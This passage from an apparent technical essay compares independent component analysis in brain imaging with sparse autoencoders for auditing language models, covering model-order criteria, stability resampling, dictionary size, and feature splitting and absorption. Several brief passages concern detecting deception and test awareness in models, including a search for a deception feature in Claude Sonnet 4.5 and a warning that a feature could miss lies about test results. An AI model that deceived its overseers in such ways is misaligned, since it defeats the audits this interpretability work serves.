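Like the loss of a ReLU SAE, this objective combines a reconstruction error with a penalty on total activity. The penalty favours axes that each match one source. With such axes, a sample in which one source is active at strength 1 and the other is silent has a total activity of 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same sample has an activity of 0.71 on each axis, for a total of 1.41. *ICA-based sparse feature recovery from fMRI datasets* (2010) states that, on data from sparse sources, ICA amounts to sparse coding, the family of methods to which SAEs belong.

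The two methods then correspond as follows.

| | ICA on fMRI | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | a voxel | a token |
| Numbers per sample | one per image | one per dimension of the layer |
| One part | a map over voxels, with a time course | activity over tokens, with a direction |
| Sparse means | most voxels are near zero on the map | most tokens do not activate the feature |
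| The analyst chooses | the model order | the dictionary size and the sparsity level |

An SAE sets most activity to exactly zero, whereas ICA leaves many small values in its maps. Brain researchers usually remove the small values afterwards with a threshold. *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging* (2025) describes an alternative in which ICA's objective also penalizes absolute values, which encourages exact zeros.

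Small values can carry information, as Daubechies and colleagues found in scans of people looking at pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses and cats. With all the categories in one run, ICA returned a single component that followed every block of pictures. The team then rebuilt the data into separate runs for each category. The Infomax components identified the right category 89% of the time, and 80% without the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories. A standard threshold would have removed more than 60% of the remaining voxels, and accuracy fell sharply without them. An SAE has this kind of threshold built in, so it might also lose weak but informative activity. That could explain Google DeepMind's finding that SAE reconstructions had lost information about harmful requests.

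### ICA on language models

If ICA and SAEs pick up similar structure, ICA should also work on a language model. In an early test in 2023, researchers developing SAEs ran ICA as a baseline on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The ICA directions scored no better than single neurons on automatic interpretation.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that earlier researchers underestimated ICA, partly because standard software works poorly on language model activations. In June 2026 they reported results for GPT-2 Small and two newer open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million activations from each layer, at random positions in a standard collection of texts, and changed the usual FastICA procedure in three ways.

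Before the analysis, they divided each activation vector by its length (row normalization) because a few tokens have extremely large activations that can dominate the fit.

Liu and Han also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally finishes when every component has stopped changing, so a few components that keep changing can cause a whole layer to fail. They accepted a layer if 95% of its components had stopped changing, and marked the remaining components as unstable.

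If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

With the full number of components, 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed under the ordinary procedure. Row normalization alone raised this to 8, the relaxed rule alone to 6, and both together to 10.

These rules make ICA usable, but they do not show that the components are real. Halving sets the model order by what the algorithm can fit, which may have little to do with how many parts the layer contains. A component that settles within one run may also not return in another. With row normalization and the strict rule, 9 layers passed on only 1,000 activations, compared with 8 on a million. With so few points in 768 dimensions, strongly non-Gaussian directions can appear by chance, so passing is weak evidence that the components are real.

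Some evidence on repeated runs comes from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, fitted ICA to 25 of them and found that different random starts reliably gave the same components. Their main results used only 32 components, because ICA with more components failed to converge or gave no clear signal on their small datasets.

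People could usually make sense of Liu and Han's components. Expert annotators labelled 150 random components and were highly confident about 127. A second expert then tested each of those 127 labels by writing sentences that should and should not activate the component, and fully supported 121. For example, one GPT-2 component scored −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". These results are much more encouraging than the 2023 baseline, but the models were different and people did the scoring instead of an automatic method, so better fitting may not explain the whole improvement.

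The most strongly non-Gaussian components tended to respond to single tokens or short phrases, while components that depended on more context were closer to Gaussian (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Auditors most need to detect deception and awareness of being tested, but these probably depend on a lot of context, so ICA may be weakest at finding them.

### How ICA compared with SAEs

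Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as world news, from only a few components or features. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In targeted probe perturbation, the tester removes the features most associated with one concept and checks whether classifiers for that concept lose more accuracy than classifiers for other concepts. ICA did better than the SAEs when the tester removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the tester removed more.

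The perturbation result deserves little weight because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the test unreliable at its standard settings and recommended against using it to evaluate SAEs. The most reliable metric tested was a variant of sparse probing, though even that struggled to separate versions of the same type of SAE. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that ICA is roughly as good as public SAEs at concentrating information about familiar concepts, but not that it is better.

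Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were considerably more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training does not explicitly reward this. Sparse reconstruction and independent component analysis, which searches for non-Gaussian directions, evidently lead to some of the same structure.

Liu and Han also found the closest SAE feature to each ICA component, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most matches were moderate. Among the 50 GPT-2 components in the labelling study, the lowest similarity was 0.10, the median example 0.44 and the highest 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be about 0.15, so the median is far above chance but the lowest is no better than chance. The median example was the "after" component, and its matching SAE feature was the most active one on the same token.

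A second method can also expose a bad label. One Gemma component seemed to respond to stories about women, but the public label of its closest SAE feature was about positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han tested the SAE feature on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms, and it reached 99.5. It fell to 77.0 with a man as the subject and to 40.75 on a similar sentence about a man who liked cars, football and video games, so the public label had missed the role of gender.

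### Where the comparison breaks down

ICA can return at most one component per dimension of the data, whereas the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier had about 21 features per dimension. Whitening also prevents ICA components from correlating on the data used for the fit. An SAE has no such constraint, so it can contain near-duplicates and rebuild the same activations in many ways. These differences weaken any lesson that depends on a number, such as a stability cutoff, because the number may mean something different for an SAE. But they strengthen the case for repeated runs, since an SAE has more ways to produce a different answer each time.

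Auditors also have better data, because they can record activations exactly and in any quantity. *Analysis of Residual Dependencies of Independent Components Extracted from fMRI Data* (Vanello, Ricciardi and Landini, 2015) reports that noise and short recordings make fMRI components only approximately independent. Lessons about scanner noise therefore have limited relevance to audits. Those about resampling still apply strongly, because the choice of text can affect an audit's result and auditors can easily collect more text.

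Computing power can still be a constraint. Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, according to figures that Liu and Han cite. Retraining a collection of that size with several seeds would take a lot of computing power. Repeating ICA on a million activations takes much less, which makes it attractive as a second check.

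An auditor can also change a model's activations and observe the effect, as Anthropic did when it inhibited features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brain imaging researchers can rarely do anything similar. The indirect checks used in brain imaging therefore matter less for positive findings, because an intervention directly tests whether a feature affects behaviour. The lessons from brain imaging still apply fully to negative findings, where the auditor has no feature to inhibit.

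Brain researchers have one advantage, which is that they can use anatomy to judge whether a component is physiologically plausible. Vanello and colleagues describe one such check, based on whether a component's map resembles the field of a simple electrical source. Atlases of known brain networks also indicate how sparse a map should be. *Information Assisted Dictionary Learning for fMRI data analysis* (2018) reports that even the least sparse networks in the atlases examined left roughly 85% of the brain empty. Nobody has an atlas of a language model, so an auditor has no comparable reference for the sparsity level of an SAE. This makes brain imaging's methods for recognising artifacts harder to copy, and it makes stability more important because an auditor has fewer other reasons to reject a bad feature.

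Auditors can partly make up for this by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether a method finds it. Brain researchers have mostly lacked such a test. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) wrote that there was little empirical evidence that common methods for analysing neural recordings work, and proposed trying them on artificial networks first. Standard brain-imaging practices may therefore be worth testing on a model with a planted behaviour before auditors adopt them.

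## How did brain imaging decide how many components to extract?

Anyone who runs ICA on an fMRI scan has to choose the number of components, called the model order, before seeing any of them. Brain researchers built statisticians' formulas for choosing this number into their standard software, but on real scans the results can differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Missing, split and invented components

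Majeed and Avison added an artificial response to scans of a resting monkey, changing the signal by 0.4% in the small patches of cortex that respond to touch on two of the fingers. With 10 components, ICA returned a map that closely matched the patches, but with fewer than 9, no map did. A weak response in a small area adds so little variance that the PCA step discards it when too few components are kept.

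With 50 components, ICA split the response between two maps. The added signal had the same size and timing in every voxel of the patches, so the split didn't correspond to anything in the data. An analyst who didn't know this could easily have reported two separate brain areas.

High orders can also produce components that match no real source, which researchers call "spikes and bumps". Such a map is close to zero everywhere except at one small, intense spot. ICA favors these maps because it looks for maps that are far from Gaussian. By the formula given earlier for an on-off map, a map with one active voxel among 10,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000, compared with about 15 for a map of a network that covers 5% of the brain. Keeping more directions gives the algorithm more ways to combine noise into a spike.

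Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, found these artifacts in a very large set of scans. Most were narrow streaks, rarely more than three voxels wide and about ten voxels long, scattered across all types of tissue. Three measurements separated them from known brain networks:

- The strongest voxel was more than 6 standard deviations from the map's average.
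- The largest cluster had fewer than 5,000 voxels (40 cubic centimetres).
- The average strength outside that cluster was below 0.035.

A random map could easily meet one of these conditions, and about 95% of random maps would meet the one on cluster size, but fewer than 5 in 100,000 would meet all three. Artifacts were a small minority of the components at every order, but the dataset was unusually large and clean.

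### Counting eigenvalues

PCA gives each direction an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along that direction. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and the data unlimited, every direction with only noise would have the same eigenvalue, and every direction with some signal would have a larger one. The analyst could then count the larger eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues of real data decline gradually. Some researchers plot them in order and look for a bend, and others keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 99.9%. In *Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis for Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Beckmann and Smith proposed a form of ICA that includes noise in the model and estimates the number of components from the data. In their chapter *Model order selection*, they reject both shortcuts. The bend is often ambiguous in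 fMRI data, and any percentage is arbitrary because the reconstruction always improves as the number of components rises.

Limited data add a further complication, because the eigenvalues of pure noise spread out even when there is nothing to find. For p images of N independent voxels, with a noise variance of 1, they lie roughly between

(1 − √(p/N))² and (1 + √(p/N))²

A formal criterion therefore has to decide whether the discarded eigenvalues are equal enough to be noise. The usual formulas, which Wax and Kailath derived in 1985, start with a measure of fit for each candidate order k:

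L(k) = N(p − k) · ln(geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

Both means are over the p − k smallest eigenvalues. They are equal only if those eigenvalues are all the same, so L is 0 for perfectly even noise and negative otherwise. L alone would always favour more components, so the criteria add a penalty based on the number of free parameters:

G(k) = k(2p − k) + 1

AIC(k) = −L(k) + G(k)

MDL(k) = −L(k) + ½ · G(k) · ln N

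The analyst picks the number of components, k, with the lowest score. The score can be Akaike's information criterion (AIC) or minimum description length (MDL), also called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). MDL's penalty for extra components grows with the amount of data, so it usually selects fewer components than AIC.

Suppose that six images produce the eigenvalues 6, 3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The last four are noise with a true variance of 1, so the correct number of components is 2. With 100 independent voxels, the eigenvalues of pure noise could range from about 0.57 to 1.55, and these four are well inside that range. For k = 2, the four noise eigenvalues have an arithmetic mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.9873. L is therefore −5.1, G is 21, and AIC is 5.1 + 21 = 26.1.

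| k | G | AIC, N = 100 | MDL, N = 100 | AIC, N = 2,000 | MDL, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 75.5 | 91.1 | 1,281.2 | 1,314.8 |
| 2 | 21 | 26.1 | 53.4 | 122.7 | 181.6 |
| 3 | 28 | 30.6 | 67.1 | 80.4 | 158.8 |
| 4 | 33 | 33.3 | 76.3 | 39.9 | 132.3 |
| 5 | 36 | 36.0 | 82.9 | 36.0 | 136.8 |

Both criteria correctly select 2 components when N is 100.

Beckmann and Smith preferred a third criterion, which comes from Minka, in *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*. It estimates how probable the data would be with k components, averaged over every possible setting of those components, and selects the k with the highest probability. The exact average is hard to compute, so Minka used a standard shortcut called the Laplace approximation:

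ln p(data | k) ≈ ln p(U) − (N/2) · (ln λ₁ + … + ln λₖ) − (N(p − k)/2) · ln v + ((m + k)/2) · ln 2π − ½ ln |A| − (k/2) · ln N

Here λ₁ to λₖ are the eigenvalues kept, v is the average of the discarded ones, and m is pk − k(k + 1)/2. The term p(U) is a uniform prior over all possible sets of directions, and |A| measures how precisely the data determine them. Dropping every term that doesn't grow with N leaves a version of BIC. For the six eigenvalues with 100 voxels, the Laplace approximation also selects two components.

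Minka warned that such estimates are meant for representing data accurately and may not suit other purposes, such as extracting the most important features. On 301 photographs of faces, the method selected 120 dimensions, far more than a person would use to describe a face. Using ICA to find interpretable networks is closer to extracting important features than to representing data accurately.

### Neighbouring voxels are not separate samples

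All these formulas treat the N voxels as independent samples. In a real scan, neighbouring voxels have similar values because the scanner blurs the image slightly, and researchers usually blur it further to reduce noise.

The right half of the table shows the effect for a scan with 2,000 voxels but only as much independent information as 100. The noise eigenvalues spread as widely as they would for 100 voxels, but the formulas use 2,000, for which noise eigenvalues would range only from about 0.89 to 1.11. The values 1.2 and 0.8 therefore look like structure. AIC selects 5 components, and MDL and the Laplace approximation both select 4, although the eigenvalues are the same as before.

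In 2006, Li, Adalı and Calhoun, in *Sample Dependence Correction for Order Selection in FMRI Analysis*, proposed replacing N with an estimate of the number of independent samples. They relied on the entropy rate, which measures how much new information each value in a sequence adds to the ones before it. For a Gaussian sequence with variance 1 and power spectrum s(ω), the entropy rate is

h = ln √(2πe) + (1/4π) ∫ ln s(ω) dω

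with the integral running from −π to π. The highest possible value is ln √(2πe), about 1.42, and a sequence reaches it only if its values are independent. The correction has three steps:

1. Take the principal components with the least variance, which are mostly noise and nearly Gaussian.
2. Keep every second voxel, then every third, and so on, until the entropy rate reaches its maximum.
3. If that happens when one voxel in i remains, use N/i in the formulas instead of N.

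In the example, i would be 20, and all three criteria would return to the right answer.

Li and colleagues tested the correction on simulated scans with eight sources. After smoothing, AIC, MDL and a related criterion all greatly overestimated the number of sources without the correction, but were right in most cases with it. The team also tested real scans of 12 people doing a visual and motor task, for which the true number was unknown. Smoothing raised the uncorrected estimates, which makes little sense because smoothing can only remove information. It lowered the corrected estimates slightly.

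The correction deals with similarity between neighbouring voxels, but successive images also resemble each other because breathing, heartbeat and other slow processes carry over from one to the next. In *An Empirical Comparison of Information-Theoretic Criteria*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2011) simulated scans with seven sources and varied the noise. When the noise was independent over time, strong noise made every criterion miss sources, MDL most of all. When the noise carried over in time, every criterion found too many, AIC most of all. Longer scans improved the estimates when the noise was independent but usually worsened them when it carried over. Hui and colleagues recommended different criteria for different kinds of noise and concluded that none was right for all fMRI data. That advice is difficult to follow because the analyst must first know what kind of noise the scan contains.

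### Fifteen known sources

Majeed and Avison proposed a method with fewer assumptions. They reasoned that a principal component that reflects a real source should return when the analyst repeats PCA on part of the data, whereas one that reflects noise should not. Their method, bootstrap stability analysis, works as follows:

1. Run PCA on all the images in the scan.
2. Draw a random sample about a third of the size, run PCA again, and repeat this 100 times.
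3. Match the components from each repetition to the original ones and measure how similar they are.
4. Do the same with artificial noise that has gone through the same filtering and smoothing as the scan.
5. Count the components that are significantly more stable than the most prominent component of the noise.

The study compared bootstrap stability with AIC, MDL, BIC and the Laplace approximation on simulated scans with 15 sources and 300 time points, using 50 datasets at each noise level. AIC, MDL and BIC gave identical estimates. On unfiltered data, the Laplace approximation came closest to 15 on average, but its estimates varied widely between datasets. Bootstrap stability's estimates were much more consistent. The middle half never spanned more than one component, and even the outliers were within one component of the median.

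Removing all fluctuations faster than 0.1 cycles per second, a common way to reduce noise, increased the difference. At high noise levels, the four standard criteria greatly overestimated the number of sources because filtered noise no longer spreads evenly over all directions. Bootstrap stability became slightly more accurate because its comparison noise had gone through the same filter.

Bootstrap stability selected about 10 components on real scans of monkeys, taken while a device vibrated against two fingertips. The default methods of two popular programs, the Laplace approximation in MELODIC and MDL in GIFT, selected between about 50 and 170. A run with 176 components split the scan into sparse maps with small hot spots, whereas runs with about 10 recovered the expected brain areas for the two fingers.

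This is good evidence against the default settings on filtered data, but weaker evidence that 10 is the true number. Bootstrap stability tended to find too few sources in the simulations, and any it missed were probably weak ones. The simulated sources had variances of 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 225, so the five weakest together made up only 4.4% of the signal. The estimate also depended on the amount of data. When Majeed and Avison joined several runs end to end, it rose from about 11 to about 19, apparently because each run had some sources of its own.

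### Rules of thumb

Other researchers have asked how many components can be estimated from a dataset of a given size, regardless of the number of sources. *Coupling of Action-Perception Brain Networks during Musical Pulse Processing* (Burunat, Tsatsishvili and colleagues, 2017) discusses two rules. Estimating n components requires at least 5n² samples under the first rule and at least 25n² under the second. The study's scans covered 25,047 voxels in selected brain areas, which allows about 70 components under the first rule and 32 under the second (the paper gives about 35). Keeping 90–95% of the variance would have required several hundred components.

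These rules also assume that voxels are independent. If every 20 voxels were worth only one independent sample, the first limit would fall from 70 to 15. Burunat and colleagues note that staying below either limit does not rule out overfitting.

One group of researchers scanned 18 musicians and 18 non-musicians listening to music, to find the brain areas whose activity follows how clear the beat is. They ran ICA with 10 to 100 components, in steps of 10. The component that best matched beat clarity combined hearing and movement areas when they extracted few components, but covered mainly hearing areas when they extracted many. If they had run only one of these analyses, their conclusion about whether movement areas take part could have depended on the number of components they chose.

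### From 2 to 300 components

Wylie and colleagues did a much larger test of this kind, using scans of 1,084 healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data. Each person rested in the scanner for 15 minutes, which produced 1,200 images. The team ran ICA at every order from 2 to 10, then in steps of 10 up to 300. At the low orders, they compared each map with templates of seven well-known networks, which are sets of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together.

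The table gives the best correlation between any component and five of the templates.

| Model order | Default mode | Frontoparietal control | Somatomotor | Visual | Limbic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
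| 9 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

When ICA extracted 2 components, one combined the visual network with areas that direct attention. The other combined the frontoparietal control network, which is active in planning and decisions, with parts of the default mode network, which is most active when people are not doing a task.

The somatomotor network, which handles movement and touch, was absent at 2 and 3 components. It appeared complete at 4, while the other networks stayed much the same. None of the components in the 3-component analysis had contained it, so ICA was not simply dividing large networks into smaller ones as the number of components rose. At 10 components the network split into one part for the face and one for the body, which explains the lower correlation there.

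The results for the left executive network were even stranger. At 7 components, a single map covered the control areas on both sides of the brain. At 8, the right side had its own component and the left side had none. At 9, the left side returned as a separate component. Wylie and colleagues noticed the loss by looking at the maps. The correlations with the two-sided template don't reveal it, since the correlation is slightly higher at 8 components than at 7.

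### The snowball test

Wylie and colleagues tested whether the somatomotor network, when missing from the results, was also missing from the data. They ran ICA with 2 components, subtracted the more stable one from every person's scan, and repeated both PCA and ICA on what was left, a method called snowball ICA. After three rounds, still extracting 2 components at a time, one component correlated with the somatomotor template at 0.51, almost as well as the one found by extracting 4 components at once.

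Wylie and colleagues also checked whether PCA had discarded the somatomotor network. They kept 30 directions instead of 2 and again asked ICA for 2 components. The two resulting maps were entirely different from the earlier ones. They centred on brain fluid and general brain tissue, and neither was the somatomotor network. Wylie and colleagues concluded that the network had been within the PCA directions all along, and that ICA had missed it because it could return only two components. The snowball test shows that the network was in the scans, but not quite that it was within the original PCA directions, because each round repeats PCA on altered data and so keeps different directions. The check with 30 directions also shows that two analyses with the same model order can return unrelated components if another setting differs.

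A network may be present in the data even if it does not appear in one decomposition. The limbic network, which is involved in emotion, matched no component at any order from 2 to 10. Wylie and colleagues did not report a snowball test for it, so their low-order results do not establish whether the scans contain it. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's search for a deception feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which relied on a single SAE.

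Stability scores would not have revealed the missing network either, because they apply only to the components that ICA returned. Wylie and colleagues repeated each analysis on 50 random resamples of the participants and scored how consistently each component reappeared, with 1 as a perfect score. The median score stayed above 0.95 from 2 components, when the somatomotor network was missing, up to 300.

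Every decomposition from order 30 on also had at least one unstable component, which the median did not reflect. The lowest score at order 30 was 0.66, though the average fell below 0.9 only after order 270. Wylie and colleagues attribute part of the instability to networks that are close to splitting, which appear whole in some resamples and divided in others. When they averaged each component's score with those of its closest matches at neighbouring orders, the lowest scores rose, but some remained low, so splitting was not the only cause.

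Majeed and Avison treated a split in the monkey data as an error, but Wylie and colleagues see splitting as ICA revealing smaller networks inside larger ones. Both can be right about their own data. The artificial response in the monkey data had no parts, whereas the divisions in the human scans often followed known anatomy, such as the face and body areas, and came from more than a thousand people. A split in a small dataset with no anatomy to support it could be an error or a real smaller network.

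### Conventional numbers and several orders

Wang and Li (2015), in *Dimensionality of ICA in resting-state fMRI investigated by feature optimized classification*, looked for changes at each order from 20 to 100, using an automatic classifier to separate networks from artifacts. The numbers of networks and artifacts both kept rising almost in proportion to the order, without levelling off at a point that might have settled how many components to extract. A possible sign of a stopping point was that most components kept changing up to an order of about 33, and only a few split further beyond 40. MELODIC's own estimates for their seven datasets ranged from 21 to 38.

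Many researchers have therefore relied on convention. The most common choice for large networks is about 20 components. Wylie and colleagues found that this number worked well, with every component stable and all the major networks present, either whole or as their known subnetworks. About 70 is common for finer divisions. *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms*, a 2014 study of depression, used 75 because an influential earlier study had done so, which made the results easier to compare. *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression* (2016) used 30 as a compromise between separating networks too little and splitting them too much.

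Other researchers adjust the number until they find what they expect. In *Altered Functional Connectivity between Emotional and Cognitive Resting State Networks*, a 2014 study of bipolar disorder, the researchers started with the MDL estimate, found that some networks of interest were missing, and raised the number of components to 40, at which point all of them appeared. Majeed and Avison object that this kind of tuning "defeats the very purpose of data driven analysis". Tuning has some justification, since a well-established network that fails to appear is a good sign that the number is wrong. But this check only works for networks the researcher already knows about.

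Researchers still use formal criteria. *Altered dynamic functional connectivity in adults with rural left-behind experience*, published in August 2026, used minimum description length (MDL) to choose 20 components, then repeated ICA 100 times to check their stability. *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data* (2023) used two formal estimates, of about 72 and 77 components, only as a starting point. It ran ICA 300 times at each number of components from 25 to 110, in steps of five, compared how well the runs agreed, and chose 100 components.

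Researchers increasingly report several orders together instead of choosing one. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* (2013) found 20 and 70 components the most informative, but considered neither superior and recommended analysing more than one order. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* (2019) used 15, 40 and 100 to check whether its results depended on the number of components, which it called "an analytic choice". The Human Connectome Project now publishes decompositions of its scans with 15, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300 components. Wylie and colleagues would add very low orders to that set, and regard no order as inherently better than another, provided that researchers remove the artifacts.

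## How large should a dictionary of model features be?

ICA's model order has two counterparts in an SAE, dictionary size and sparsity level, and each changes which features the SAE learns. A larger dictionary can represent more concepts, but it can also split or distort concepts that a smaller one keeps whole, so training the largest dictionary that compute allows is not a safe default.

### How researchers choose the settings

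The true number of features in a model is unknown, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so researchers choose the dictionary size in other ways.

The simplest way to choose a dictionary's size is to use a rule of thumb. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gave each dictionary four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and set the sparsity penalty so that about 50 features were active at a time.

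Other studies compare several settings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used three criteria: how well the dictionary rebuilt the model's vectors, how often the model still ranked the same token first with the rebuilt vectors, and how many features were rarely or never active. In one comparison, doubling the dictionary size improved the first two but left more features rarely active, so neither size was best on all three.

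*ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, compared dictionary sizes only by how many features went unused. When the dictionary grew 32-fold, from 2,048 features to 65,536, the number that were ever active grew only about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228. The researchers chose the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. That is reasonable for summarising a single concept, which was their aim, but an auditor who did the same would lose thousands of features that respond to something, and the rare features among them might be the important ones.

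A fourth approach is to pick the dictionary size that scores best on a task. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors. They tried to make each model forget one author by turning down the features that were more active for that author than for the others. Their score divides the damage to the model's predictions about the target author by the damage to its predictions about the rest, so a score of 1 means the intervention was not selective.

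| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8,192 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16,384 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32,768 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

The smallest dictionary was best for GPT-2 Small, and the largest was best for the other three models. Someone who had tried only the two smallest sizes on GPT-2 Large could easily have concluded that it had no separate features for these authors. However, Hatua and colleagues used the same penalty settings at every size, which does not keep the number of active features constant, so some of the improvement may come from a change in sparsity.

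Trying many sizes also takes a lot of computing power, according to Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, who say the recommended approach is to train dictionaries in a range of sizes and evaluate each one.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that respond to the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. In one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. A classifier that used both features was much better at recognising words starting with L than one that used a single feature. This kind of splitting does little harm, since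 the two features are easy to find and together cover the concept.

Feature absorption is worse. Another of these SAEs has a feature that is active on words starting with S, such as "snake", and looks like a reliable detector, but it is inactive on the word "short". A second feature, for the word "short", is active instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". This component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the second feature is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed the second feature's contribution, the model became much worse at giving the first letter of "short", but removing everything except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

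A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for "short". At the word "short", the activations are s + w.

| Dictionary | Active at "short" | Strengths | Total activity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | both features | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | only the second | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

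Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second needs one active feature instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The feature for s must then be inactive on "short", or the S component would appear twice. The same can happen whenever one concept always occurs with a broader one.

*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates are probably underestimates, because the test counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature activates in its place. The researchers warn specifically against relying on features to track deceptive behaviour. A feature could activate on most lies but not on lies about test results, for example, and the usual list of texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal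 the gap.

### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on the model's true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones).

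To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method, called stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one:

1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, count the feature as novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
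3. If the similarity is higher, swap the feature (with any others that match the same direction) for its counterpart, because adding it would represent the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were novel compared with a smaller dictionary of 768 features. Adding a novel feature to the smaller dictionary generally reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where that phrase occurred, the squared error rose by 0.589 for the smaller dictionary and 0.293 for the larger one.

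By the same count, the larger dictionary's other 879 features covered roughly what 768 features had covered before. Doubling the size therefore added many new concepts and also changed how some of the old ones were divided among features.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the labels of the parts, it picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

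The sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features, which can lead a larger dictionary to combine concepts. To describe three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The model may still handle colour and shape separately.

The evidence against completeness is strong, at least for dictionaries of these sizes, but the evidence against atomic features is somewhat weaker. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's feature directions, and combinations of the parts it found did not capture the rest. Leask and colleagues did not rule out canonical features, and their method does not identify the right dictionary size for a given task. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever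 suits the purpose.

### When too few features are active

Researchers usually present sparsity as a trade-off, in which fewer active features make a dictionary easier to interpret but less accurate. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that allowing too few active features also makes the dictionary learn the wrong features.

They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and let some features occur together more or less often than chance would predict. They then trained SAEs with 50 features at three sparsity levels:

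- With 11 active, the SAE recovered every feature exactly.
- With 18 active, it recovered many of them correctly and mixed up others.
- With 5 active, every feature was a mixture.

Reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem. With both limited to 5 active features, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary of the 50 correct features had an error of 4.88, so an analyst choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary.

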